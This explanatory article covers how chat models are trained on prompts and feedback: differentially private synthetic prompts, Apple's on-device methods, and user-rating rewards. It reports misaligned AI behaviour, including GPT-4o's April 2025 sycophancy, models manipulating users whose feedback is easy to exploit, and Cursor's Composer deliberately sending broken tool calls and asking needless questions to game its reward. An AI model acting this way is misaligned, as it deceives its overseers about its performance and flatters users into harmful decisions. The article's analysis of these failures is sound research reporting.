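In ordinary training, each prompt produces a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how to adjust the model's parameters to make that prompt more likely. Private training shrinks any gradient above a set size, so no single prompt can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined gradients of each batch, which here contained about 4,096 prompts. The noise largely hides one user's phone number, which appears in a single gradient, but the model can still learn what thousands of requests for help with Python have in common.

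The limit on gradient size also affected the length of the generated prompts. Long prompts tended to have larger gradients, so a low limit shrank those gradients the most, and the generator learned to write short prompts. A high limit required more noise. Yu and colleagues chose a value in between, where the generated prompts most closely matched the real ones.

The researchers then had the generator write a million prompts. The guarantee covers anything a developer does with the generator's output, as long as the developer doesn't go back to the real data. So raters can read the prompts, and the company can publish them, without weakening the guarantee.

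To test the protection, the researchers planted six secrets in the training data, each an invented prompt containing a phone number or address. Two appeared once, two ten times and two 100 times. In 100,000 prompts, a generator trained without privacy protection reproduced one of the secrets that appeared ten times and both that appeared 100 times. The private generators reproduced none of the six. The unprotected generator didn't reproduce either secret that appeared once, but it ranked one of them 50th most likely among 10,000 alternatives. The best rank from the generator with ε at 2.86 was 4,142nd. The test was small, but its results fit the theory.

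### Correcting the mix

The noise in training also distorts the prompt distribution. Yu and colleagues corrected this by choosing a subset of the generated prompts to match the real ones. They used embeddings to group the generated prompts into clusters by meaning. Software then assigned each real prompt to its nearest cluster, counted the real prompts in each, and added noise to the counts.

Suppose a generator has written 3,000 prompts, and a developer wants about 1,000 that match 1,000 real ones:

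| Cluster | Generated prompts | Real prompts | Count after noise | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python questions | 600 | 520 | 528 | 528 |
| Emails to write | 900 | 450 | 439 | 439 |
| No clear subject | 1,500 | 30 | 24 | 24 |

Half of the generated prompts fall in a cluster with no clear subject, compared with only 3% of the real ones. The developer randomly picks 528 Python prompts, 439 email prompts and 24 from the cluster with no clear subject. This raises the share of Python prompts from 20% to 53%, close to their real share of 52%. A set of 1,200 prompts would need 634 Python prompts, so the developer would have to generate more.

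One person's Python question changes the real count by only one, for example from 520 to 521, and the noise hides the difference. The experiment used 1,000 clusters with an average of 180 real prompts each, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The counts were accurate enough to be useful, and releasing them raised ε only from 5.94 to 5.98. More clusters can capture finer differences between topics, but each then holds fewer prompts, so the noise distorts the counts more. Past a certain number of clusters, the match between synthetic and real prompts stopped improving or got worse.

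The largest real cluster contained Python questions, while the clusters with the fewest real prompts had no coherent subject. Selecting 180,000 prompts required generating about 574,000 with ε near 6 and 743,000 with ε near 3, because the stronger privacy guarantee at the lower ε made the generator's initial prompts worse.

This step can only choose among prompts the generator has written. If users ask how to appeal a disability benefits decision and the generator has produced no such prompts, the software will count the users' prompts in the nearest cluster, perhaps letters of complaint. The final set will then include more prompts about letters of complaint but still none about benefits appeals.

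### How well the synthetic prompts worked

Yu and colleagues measured the match with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that approaches 1 as the distributions of two sets of text become more alike. With ε at 5.98, the selected prompts scored 0.975 against the real ones, up from 0.912 before selection. With ε at 2.91, they scored 0.967. Prompts from FLAN, the collection of research tasks that OpenAI compared with InstructGPT, scored 0.124.

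MAUVE is somewhat biased towards this method, because both MAUVE and the selection step compare counts of prompts in clusters, using the same kind of embedding. But selection also raised a simpler score, based on which words appear, from 0.942 to 0.961, so the improvement isn't just a result of that bias.

To see whether a closer match produced better models, the researchers trained copies of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to imitate answers, a step that comes before RLHF. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for every set of 180,000 prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on FLAN prompts, using 800 new prompts from Chatbot Arena's users:

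| Training prompts | Overall ε | Win rate against FLAN model |
|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary training | No guarantee | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, after selection | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, after selection | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, before selection | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real, private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |

The private synthetic prompts did nearly as well as the real ones, and with 800 test prompts, the 1.1-point gap could be due to chance. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, the one trained on synthetic prompts won 48.0% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equal. Selecting prompts improved the result more than relaxing the privacy guarantee did, since selected prompts with ε at 2.91 beat unselected ones with ε at 5.94.

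Training privately on the real prompts worked worst, although it used nearly the same ε as the best synthetic set. Yu and colleagues suspect that the answers caused this. GPT-3.5 wrote them in response to private prompts, so they needed protection too, and they were much longer than the prompts. With synthetic prompts, only the generator has to be trained with noise, and the final model can be trained on the answers normally. Training the final model privately also wouldn't stop raters from reading the real prompts.

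These results separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers better than OpenAI's comparison with FLAN did, because the same model answered every set of prompts and the training was the same. The model trained on real users' prompts still easily outperformed the FLAN model, though the test prompts came from the same website as the real training prompts. On AlpacaEval, a test with 805 prompts from public collections, the model trained on real prompts beat an older OpenAI model 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on private synthetic prompts and 63.9% for the FLAN model. The advantage over FLAN extends beyond Chatbot Arena, but the gap between real and synthetic prompts was larger on this test, at 2.6 points.

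The experiment is good evidence that users' prompts are better for training than research tasks. But none of these sets contained prompts written by raters, so it doesn't show what a company would lose by paying people to invent varied requests.

### Reinforcement learning, but no new comparisons

For reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, using PPO on 300,000 prompts from each source. Private synthetic prompts produced reward and win-rate curves close to those for real prompts, and FLAN prompts did worse. With both real and synthetic prompts, the reward kept rising late in training while the answers did worse in GPT-4 Turbo's judgements, because the model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. The synthetic prompts had a small advantage because there were only 180,000 real prompts for training, so the model saw some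 of the real ones more than once.

The reward came from a small ready-made model trained on public human comparisons. Yu and colleagues write that, ideally, people would have rated answers to the synthetic prompts and a new reward model would have been trained on those ratings, but this cost too much. The experiment therefore leaves out the stage where raters read prompts, which is where the method was meant to protect users. Showing raters synthetic prompts would provide that protection, but the experiment did not test whether the resulting comparisons would be as good as those made with real prompts.

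Synthetic prompts might be worse in ways that wouldn't show up when a model acts as judge. Raters already have to guess what a customer meant by an unclear request, and behind an unclear synthetic prompt there is no customer whose meaning they could guess. If a generator writes "Make the second paragraph sound less angry" without including the text, raters can't work out what a good answer would be. Another limit is that the models were small, and the remaining differences between real and synthetic prompts might affect larger ones in other ways.

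The method also doesn't hide prompts from the company, which has to store them to train the generator. The researchers tried several training settings on the real prompts and chose the best, and that choice itself reveals a little about those prompts. The reported ε doesn't include this privacy loss, which they call modest.

### How Apple learns from messages it doesn't collect

Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes an approach meant to keep customers' messages on their devices. Apple Intelligence is the company's set of AI features. The approach includes only people who have agreed to share usage data through the Device Analytics programme.

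Apple had used differential privacy in this programme for years before applying it to Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly chosen devices to check whether a particular fragment of a prompt has appeared on them. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, so no single answer is reliable.

Apple's account doesn't give its noise settings, but a simple example shows how this can work. Suppose 10,000 phones each report the true answer half the time and a random yes or no otherwise. A phone that has seen "dinosaur" reports yes 75% of the time, and one that hasn't reports yes 25% of the time, so ε is about 1.1. If no phone has seen the word, Apple should get about 2,500 yeses. If 1,000 phones have seen it, the total should be about 3,000, and Apple can estimate the number of those phones from the extra 500.

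Chance typically moves the total by about 43, so a word on only one phone would go unnoticed. The word would have to be on about 260 phones to raise the total by three times that amount. Apple says that with its own settings, hundreds of people have to use a term before Apple can discover it.

This works for short phrases but not for whole emails, since almost no two people write the same one. For emails, Apple uses synthetic messages:

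1. A language model writes many messages on a range of topics, without access to any user's email. Apple's example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding that reflects its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
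4. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple adds up the reports to find the messages that devices chose most often.
5. Apple uses the popular messages to make training or test data. It can also write variations, such as replacing tennis with football, and send those out for another round.

The reports serve roughly the same purpose as the cluster counts in Google's experiment. Both methods use real text to select synthetic text, and add noise to hide each individual choice. But Google's generator is trained on the real prompts, while Apple's model writes messages without seeing real ones, and the reports show only which of those messages were close. If none of the synthetic messages concerns a family dispute over a will, devices holding emails about one will pick a message on another subject. Repeated rounds can move the set closer to what people write, but each round has to start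 from the synthetic messages Apple already has.

In the 2025 account, Apple said it was using the method in test versions of its software to improve text generation in email, and would soon use it for email summaries. It planned to extend the Genmoji method to features including Image Playground, which makes pictures, and Writing Tools, which rewrites text. Apple uses what it learns about Genmoji prompts to test changes to its models on the most common kinds of request.

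Apple's account is evidence that a company can run such a system on customers' devices. Apple doesn't report how much the summaries or emoji improved, and it doesn't give ε, so outsiders can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is. Raters could compare summaries of synthetic emails without reading real ones, but Apple doesn't mention human comparisons.

### Apple's promise about user data, and its new exception

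In the same account, Apple said it didn't use "our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models, the general models behind Apple Intelligence. This is consistent with the email method if "use" means training on what people wrote. But users' emails influence which synthetic messages Apple makes into training data, so private messages can still affect the models. Differential privacy limits the effect of each person's reports, but it doesn't remove the combined influence of many people's reports, which is the reason for collecting them.

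Apple repeated the promise in 2026, when it introduced its third generation of foundation models. Apple says the training data came from public information, licensed or purchased data, open datasets, dedicated studies and synthetic data. Apple and Google had announced in January 2026 that this generation would build on Google's Gemini, according to Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*. Apple's promise about its own users doesn't cover the data Google used to train Gemini.

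Three months after presenting its new AI features in June, Apple changed its position on user data. *Apple: KI-Training jetzt doch mit persönlichen Nutzerdaten* (iphone-ticker.de, 2026) reports that Apple's promise about this data now has an exception for people who choose to contribute theirs. In iOS 27, the new iPhone software, anyone who turns on the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, sees a screen with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now", according to a 9to5Mac report quoted in Tsai's blog post *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (2026). 9to5Mac says Apple collects the same kinds of data as before from people who opt in, but can now use them to train its foundation models.

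If a user agrees, Apple can collect audio and text from Siri, dictation and the Translate app, and conversations from the new Siri app. According to iphone-ticker.de, Apple labels the data with a random device number that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the person's account. This makes it harder to connect messages from the same person, but it doesn't remove the messages' content. Tsai also quotes AppleInsider's report that "review personnel" may look at the data, and that it is unclear whether they are Apple employees or contractors. So people who opt in face the risk that Yu and colleagues described.

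Apple trains its models on these conversations only if the user agrees, while Anthropic's consumer setting allows training unless the user turns it off. Apple users can also withdraw permission later, as AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains.

AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concludes that Apple realistically needs customer data to make Siri AI work well. That may be true, since Apple can't learn from votes on synthetic emails how a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. But this is AppleInsider's interpretation. Apple's change of course shows that it wants real conversations as well as noisy statistics, but not how much those conversations improve its models.

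### Making the comparisons private too

Yu and colleagues protect users' prompts, but not the choices people make between answers. Gao and Yang developed a method for data where both are private. It takes existing comparisons and embeds each chosen and rejected answer together with its prompt. The difference between the two embeddings shows roughly what the person preferred, such as a shorter or more polite answer. The method groups similar differences into five clusters and trains a simple reward model on each, adding noise at every stage.

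A language model then writes five answers to each of a set of public prompts. Software picks one of the five reward models at random, favouring those from larger clusters, and stores the answers that model scores highest and lowest as a new comparison. If the two scores are too close, it discards the pair. The private prompts never appear in the new data, so the method needn't use any of its privacy allowance to imitate them.

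In one test, Gao and Yang treated Anthropic's public HH-RLHF comparisons as private and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged Pythia's answers against those that people had preferred in the original data. With ε at 2, the model trained on synthetic comparisons won 56.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the model trained on the real comparisons without privacy protection.

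A newer model had written the synthetic answers, and imitating the best of them brought the win rate to 55.2% before any direct preference learning. Training on the comparisons themselves added just 1.3 points, compared with 6.7 points for the real data, so the noise hadn't made the private data more useful. Gao and Yang report that their method still did better than private training on the real data when both used the same prompts or the same model to write answers.

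In another of their experiments, the result depended on which model wrote the answers. They trained a Llama 3 model on synthetic comparisons based on a different dataset, with ε at 4. It won 60.3% of the time when a Qwen model had written the answers and 42.3% when another Llama 3 model had. Private training on the real comparisons gave a win rate of 45.8%, so the synthetic data did better only with the Qwen model's answers.

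The method also starts after people have made their choices, so if paid raters compared answers to customers' prompts, they have already read those prompts. A developer could show raters only private synthetic prompts, as Yu and colleagues propose, and then use Gao and Yang's method to protect the raters' choices. Neither paper tests this combination.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, study a setting closer to Apple's, where the text stays on users' devices. They note that methods based on repeated votes can take tens of rounds, while phones are often offline. In their system, each device takes part in at most two short exchanges. The first finds groups of similar texts that many people have written. The second adds up the embeddings in each common group, with noise, and a model turns the resulting average into new text.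 They report results comparable to the best method that collects everyone's text in one place.

They also point out that differential privacy doesn't stop a model from writing something close to a user's unusual message. It limits how much that message changes the probability of the output, so a generator may still produce a very similar story about a village bakery if it was likely to do so anyway. Because this may not reassure the person who wrote the original, Bao and colleagues add a second requirement, that the output should almost never fall near a text with few similar ones in the data. This would protect that person better, but it would also leave out the unusual requests that a model has the fewest chances to learn from. The system also depends on two servers whose operators don't share what they receive. If one company controlled both, users would have to trust it to keep them separate.

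## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on users' own ratings

A person's preference between answers can be a poor guide for training even when differential privacy hides it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model more sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters people, or agrees with them when it should correct them or raise doubts. One change in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

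### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it uses several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

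Before the release, OpenAI tested the update offline, without users, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because the A/B test users had responded well, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

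Four OpenAI employees said that in tests, users preferred the new version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team warned against the release and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI's explanation, that users liked the model, may refer to the same test results.

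The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation) to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

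### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the updated model was more sycophantic and that its tests had missed this, but not that the thumbs ratings were the cause. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, more careful explanation, it said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

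An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a woman tells the model she plans to put her savings into a café, and the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher, and another change to training adds 0.2 in the same direction. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

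OpenAI could have measured how much the ratings contributed by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, but it reported no such experiment. According to The Decoder, the version it restored also had sycophancy problems, so the new reward can't have been the only source of flattery in GPT-4o. Earlier versions may still have learned from users' ratings in some other way, since OpenAI says it normally uses such ratings to shape its models.

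The A/B test was also a poor check on the thumbs reward because it used thumbs ratings too. If people click thumbs up for flattery, both training and testing will favour a flattering model. Even a company that never trains on ratings can make its product more sycophantic by repeatedly releasing whichever version users like best.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't have the written instructions that paid raters follow. They also rate only one answer, so the developer doesn't learn what they would have thought of another. The prompt also affects the rating. Someone who has just received a visa may give a thumbs-up to any cheerful reply, while someone whose dangerous request the model rightly refused may give a thumbs-down. In a comparison, both answers have the same prompt, so its effect cancels out. The scores of a reward model trained on single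 ratings can reflect the effect of the prompt rather than the quality of the answer.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested how much the missing second answer matters in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and kept one answer at random from each pair, marking it good if the rater had chosen it and bad if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. However, the labels still came from paid raters who had seen both answers, so the experiment measures the effect of the single-label format but not the effect of relying on whichever users choose to click.

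Few users rate answers. On Meta's chatbot, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, the reaction Han and colleagues later used for training. If users who enjoy a compliment rate answers more often than users who get a correct answer, the ratings will overstate how much users as a whole value compliments.

Users also rate an answer before they know how its advice will turn out. The woman with the café plan may click thumbs up today and lose her savings next year. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) lists this short-sightedness among the reasons feedback can mislead, along with a liking for validation and malicious ratings from people who want a harmful chatbot. In its experiments with simulated users, training could produce a model that manipulated the users whose feedback was easy to exploit, even when they were a very small minority.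 Manipulation of so few users could easily go unnoticed in an average satisfaction score.

Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort people's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe signs had above-average thumbs-up rates. Some users in the study sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating left when the draft appeared would miss that regret. Users may have liked something other than the harmful part of an answer, and the researchers say people may really want to defer to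 an AI.

A paid rater doesn't have to live with the result either, since she has no savings at stake and will never learn that the café failed. But the flattery in an answer to someone else's prompt isn't aimed at her, so she should find it easier to resist.

### Paid raters also favour agreement

Leaving out customers' ratings doesn't remove the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to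 be chosen.

HH-RLHF's raters wrote the prompts themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with the rater. In another experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, crowdworkers compared two answers to someone else's misconception, one that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it with an explanation. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was hard to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing falsehood higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

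The bias also appears in requests for personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 such requests from three public datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's view of the problem.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, make it possible to compare paid raters with users. The Meta team had a language model score how strongly each answer agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena's votes and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable:

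| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, HH-RLHF's paid raters favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's visitors did. Some of this agreement was harmless because the user was right. But Arena's visitors favoured agreement much more strongly than the paid raters did when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and when the stakes were high. This is some evidence that paid raters protect better against the most harmful flattery, but it isn't conclusive, because the collections contain different prompts and answers, and the groups had different instructions. Community Alignment's low figures suggest that the choice of annotators and how a developer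 asks the question can matter as much as whether the developer uses paid raters or users.

Human comparisons may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On every test, a model trained only to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models did not learn from live users' ratings, so the results don't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of GPT-4o's behaviour. But they suggest that a developer who excludes customers' ratings still needs to test for sycophancy and check the example answers used in earlier training.

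### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

A developer can learn from users' ratings how people react to a product in everyday use, which it can't learn from paid raters. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart (Love) reactions to messages from Meta AI. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people come back.

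The training data contained a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Messages with hearts were so rare that the researchers included extra ones, bringing their share to 10%. The reward model learned to predict how likely a message was to receive a heart. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot, measured on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but this is good evidence that past reactions can help a company predict how users will respond to a new model.

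Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, plus a reward for hearts with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
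| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but hearts rose only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25 gap between the first and last versions' scores means that a rater would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. The researchers write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is close to true for the middle version but a poor description of the last.

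The new models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Because people had often given hearts to friendly goodbyes, the models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the last version sometimes said "bye" repeatedly while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and judged it useful mainly for tone and style. They did not report whether the new versions agreed more often with users who were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding a model for hearts produces the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o.

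### Training a coding model on what programmers keep

Users' actions after receiving an answer can be more informative than a rating. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on programmers' reactions to its work. The company collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor earlier reported that releasing a version of Tab, which suggests code, and collecting the next round of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

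Cursor works this fast to get reactions to the model it is training rather than an older one. Anthropic updated its comparisons every week in 2022 for the same reason. Cursor also finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the method increased the number of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller changes are. Still, an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of usefulness than a good rating for a flattering answer, because flattery doesn't affect whether code works.

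Composer found ways to exploit these rewards too. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to send broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

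Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for faults that users notice. But a programmer may keep code with a hidden security flaw, and the model would then get the same reward as for secure code.

### Customers' prompts and customers' ratings are separate choices

Since a developer can use either without the other, there are four combinations of prompts and judgements:

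| Prompts | Judgements | Example | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' | Customers' | Composer | Real tasks, judged by the people who needed help | Training on private text, and rewarding whatever pleases or fools users |
| Customers' | Paid raters' | InstructGPT | Real tasks, judged under written instructions | Raters read private text and may misunderstand the request |
| In-house | Paid raters' | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | No need for customers' conversations | The mix of prompts may be unrealistic, and raters also favour agreement |
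| In-house | Customers' | A reward model trained on customers' ratings, then used with in-house prompts | Customers' preferences guide the assistant without training it directly on their words | The reward model still learns from customers' conversations |

OpenAI's suspicions about GPT-4o concern users' ratings. The thumbs reward would have remained even if OpenAI had replaced customers' prompts with in-house ones during reinforcement learning. Nor would dropping that reward have protected customers' privacy if OpenAI had continued to use their prompts. The experiments that compared real prompts with model-written ones used the same reward model throughout, so they don't help a developer decide whose ratings to use.

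A developer can use several of these combinations to train one model. Meta trained its heart reward on prompts from its product and its helpfulness reward on prompts from both annotators and the product. For safety, it combined paid annotators' judgements with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Han and colleagues found it important to use each reward model with prompts like those it was trained on. This is a problem for a developer who wants to combine customers' ratings with prompts invented by staff or a model, because a reward model trained only on customers' conversations may misjudge answers to those prompts.

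It is also hard to collect customers' ratings without their prompts. A thumbs-up means little unless the developer knows what the person asked, and under OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, giving one can allow the company to train on the whole conversation. A developer could instead ask customers to compare answers to prompts it had written, but those customers wouldn't need the answers. They would be doing a paid rater's job, probably with less instruction and no pay.
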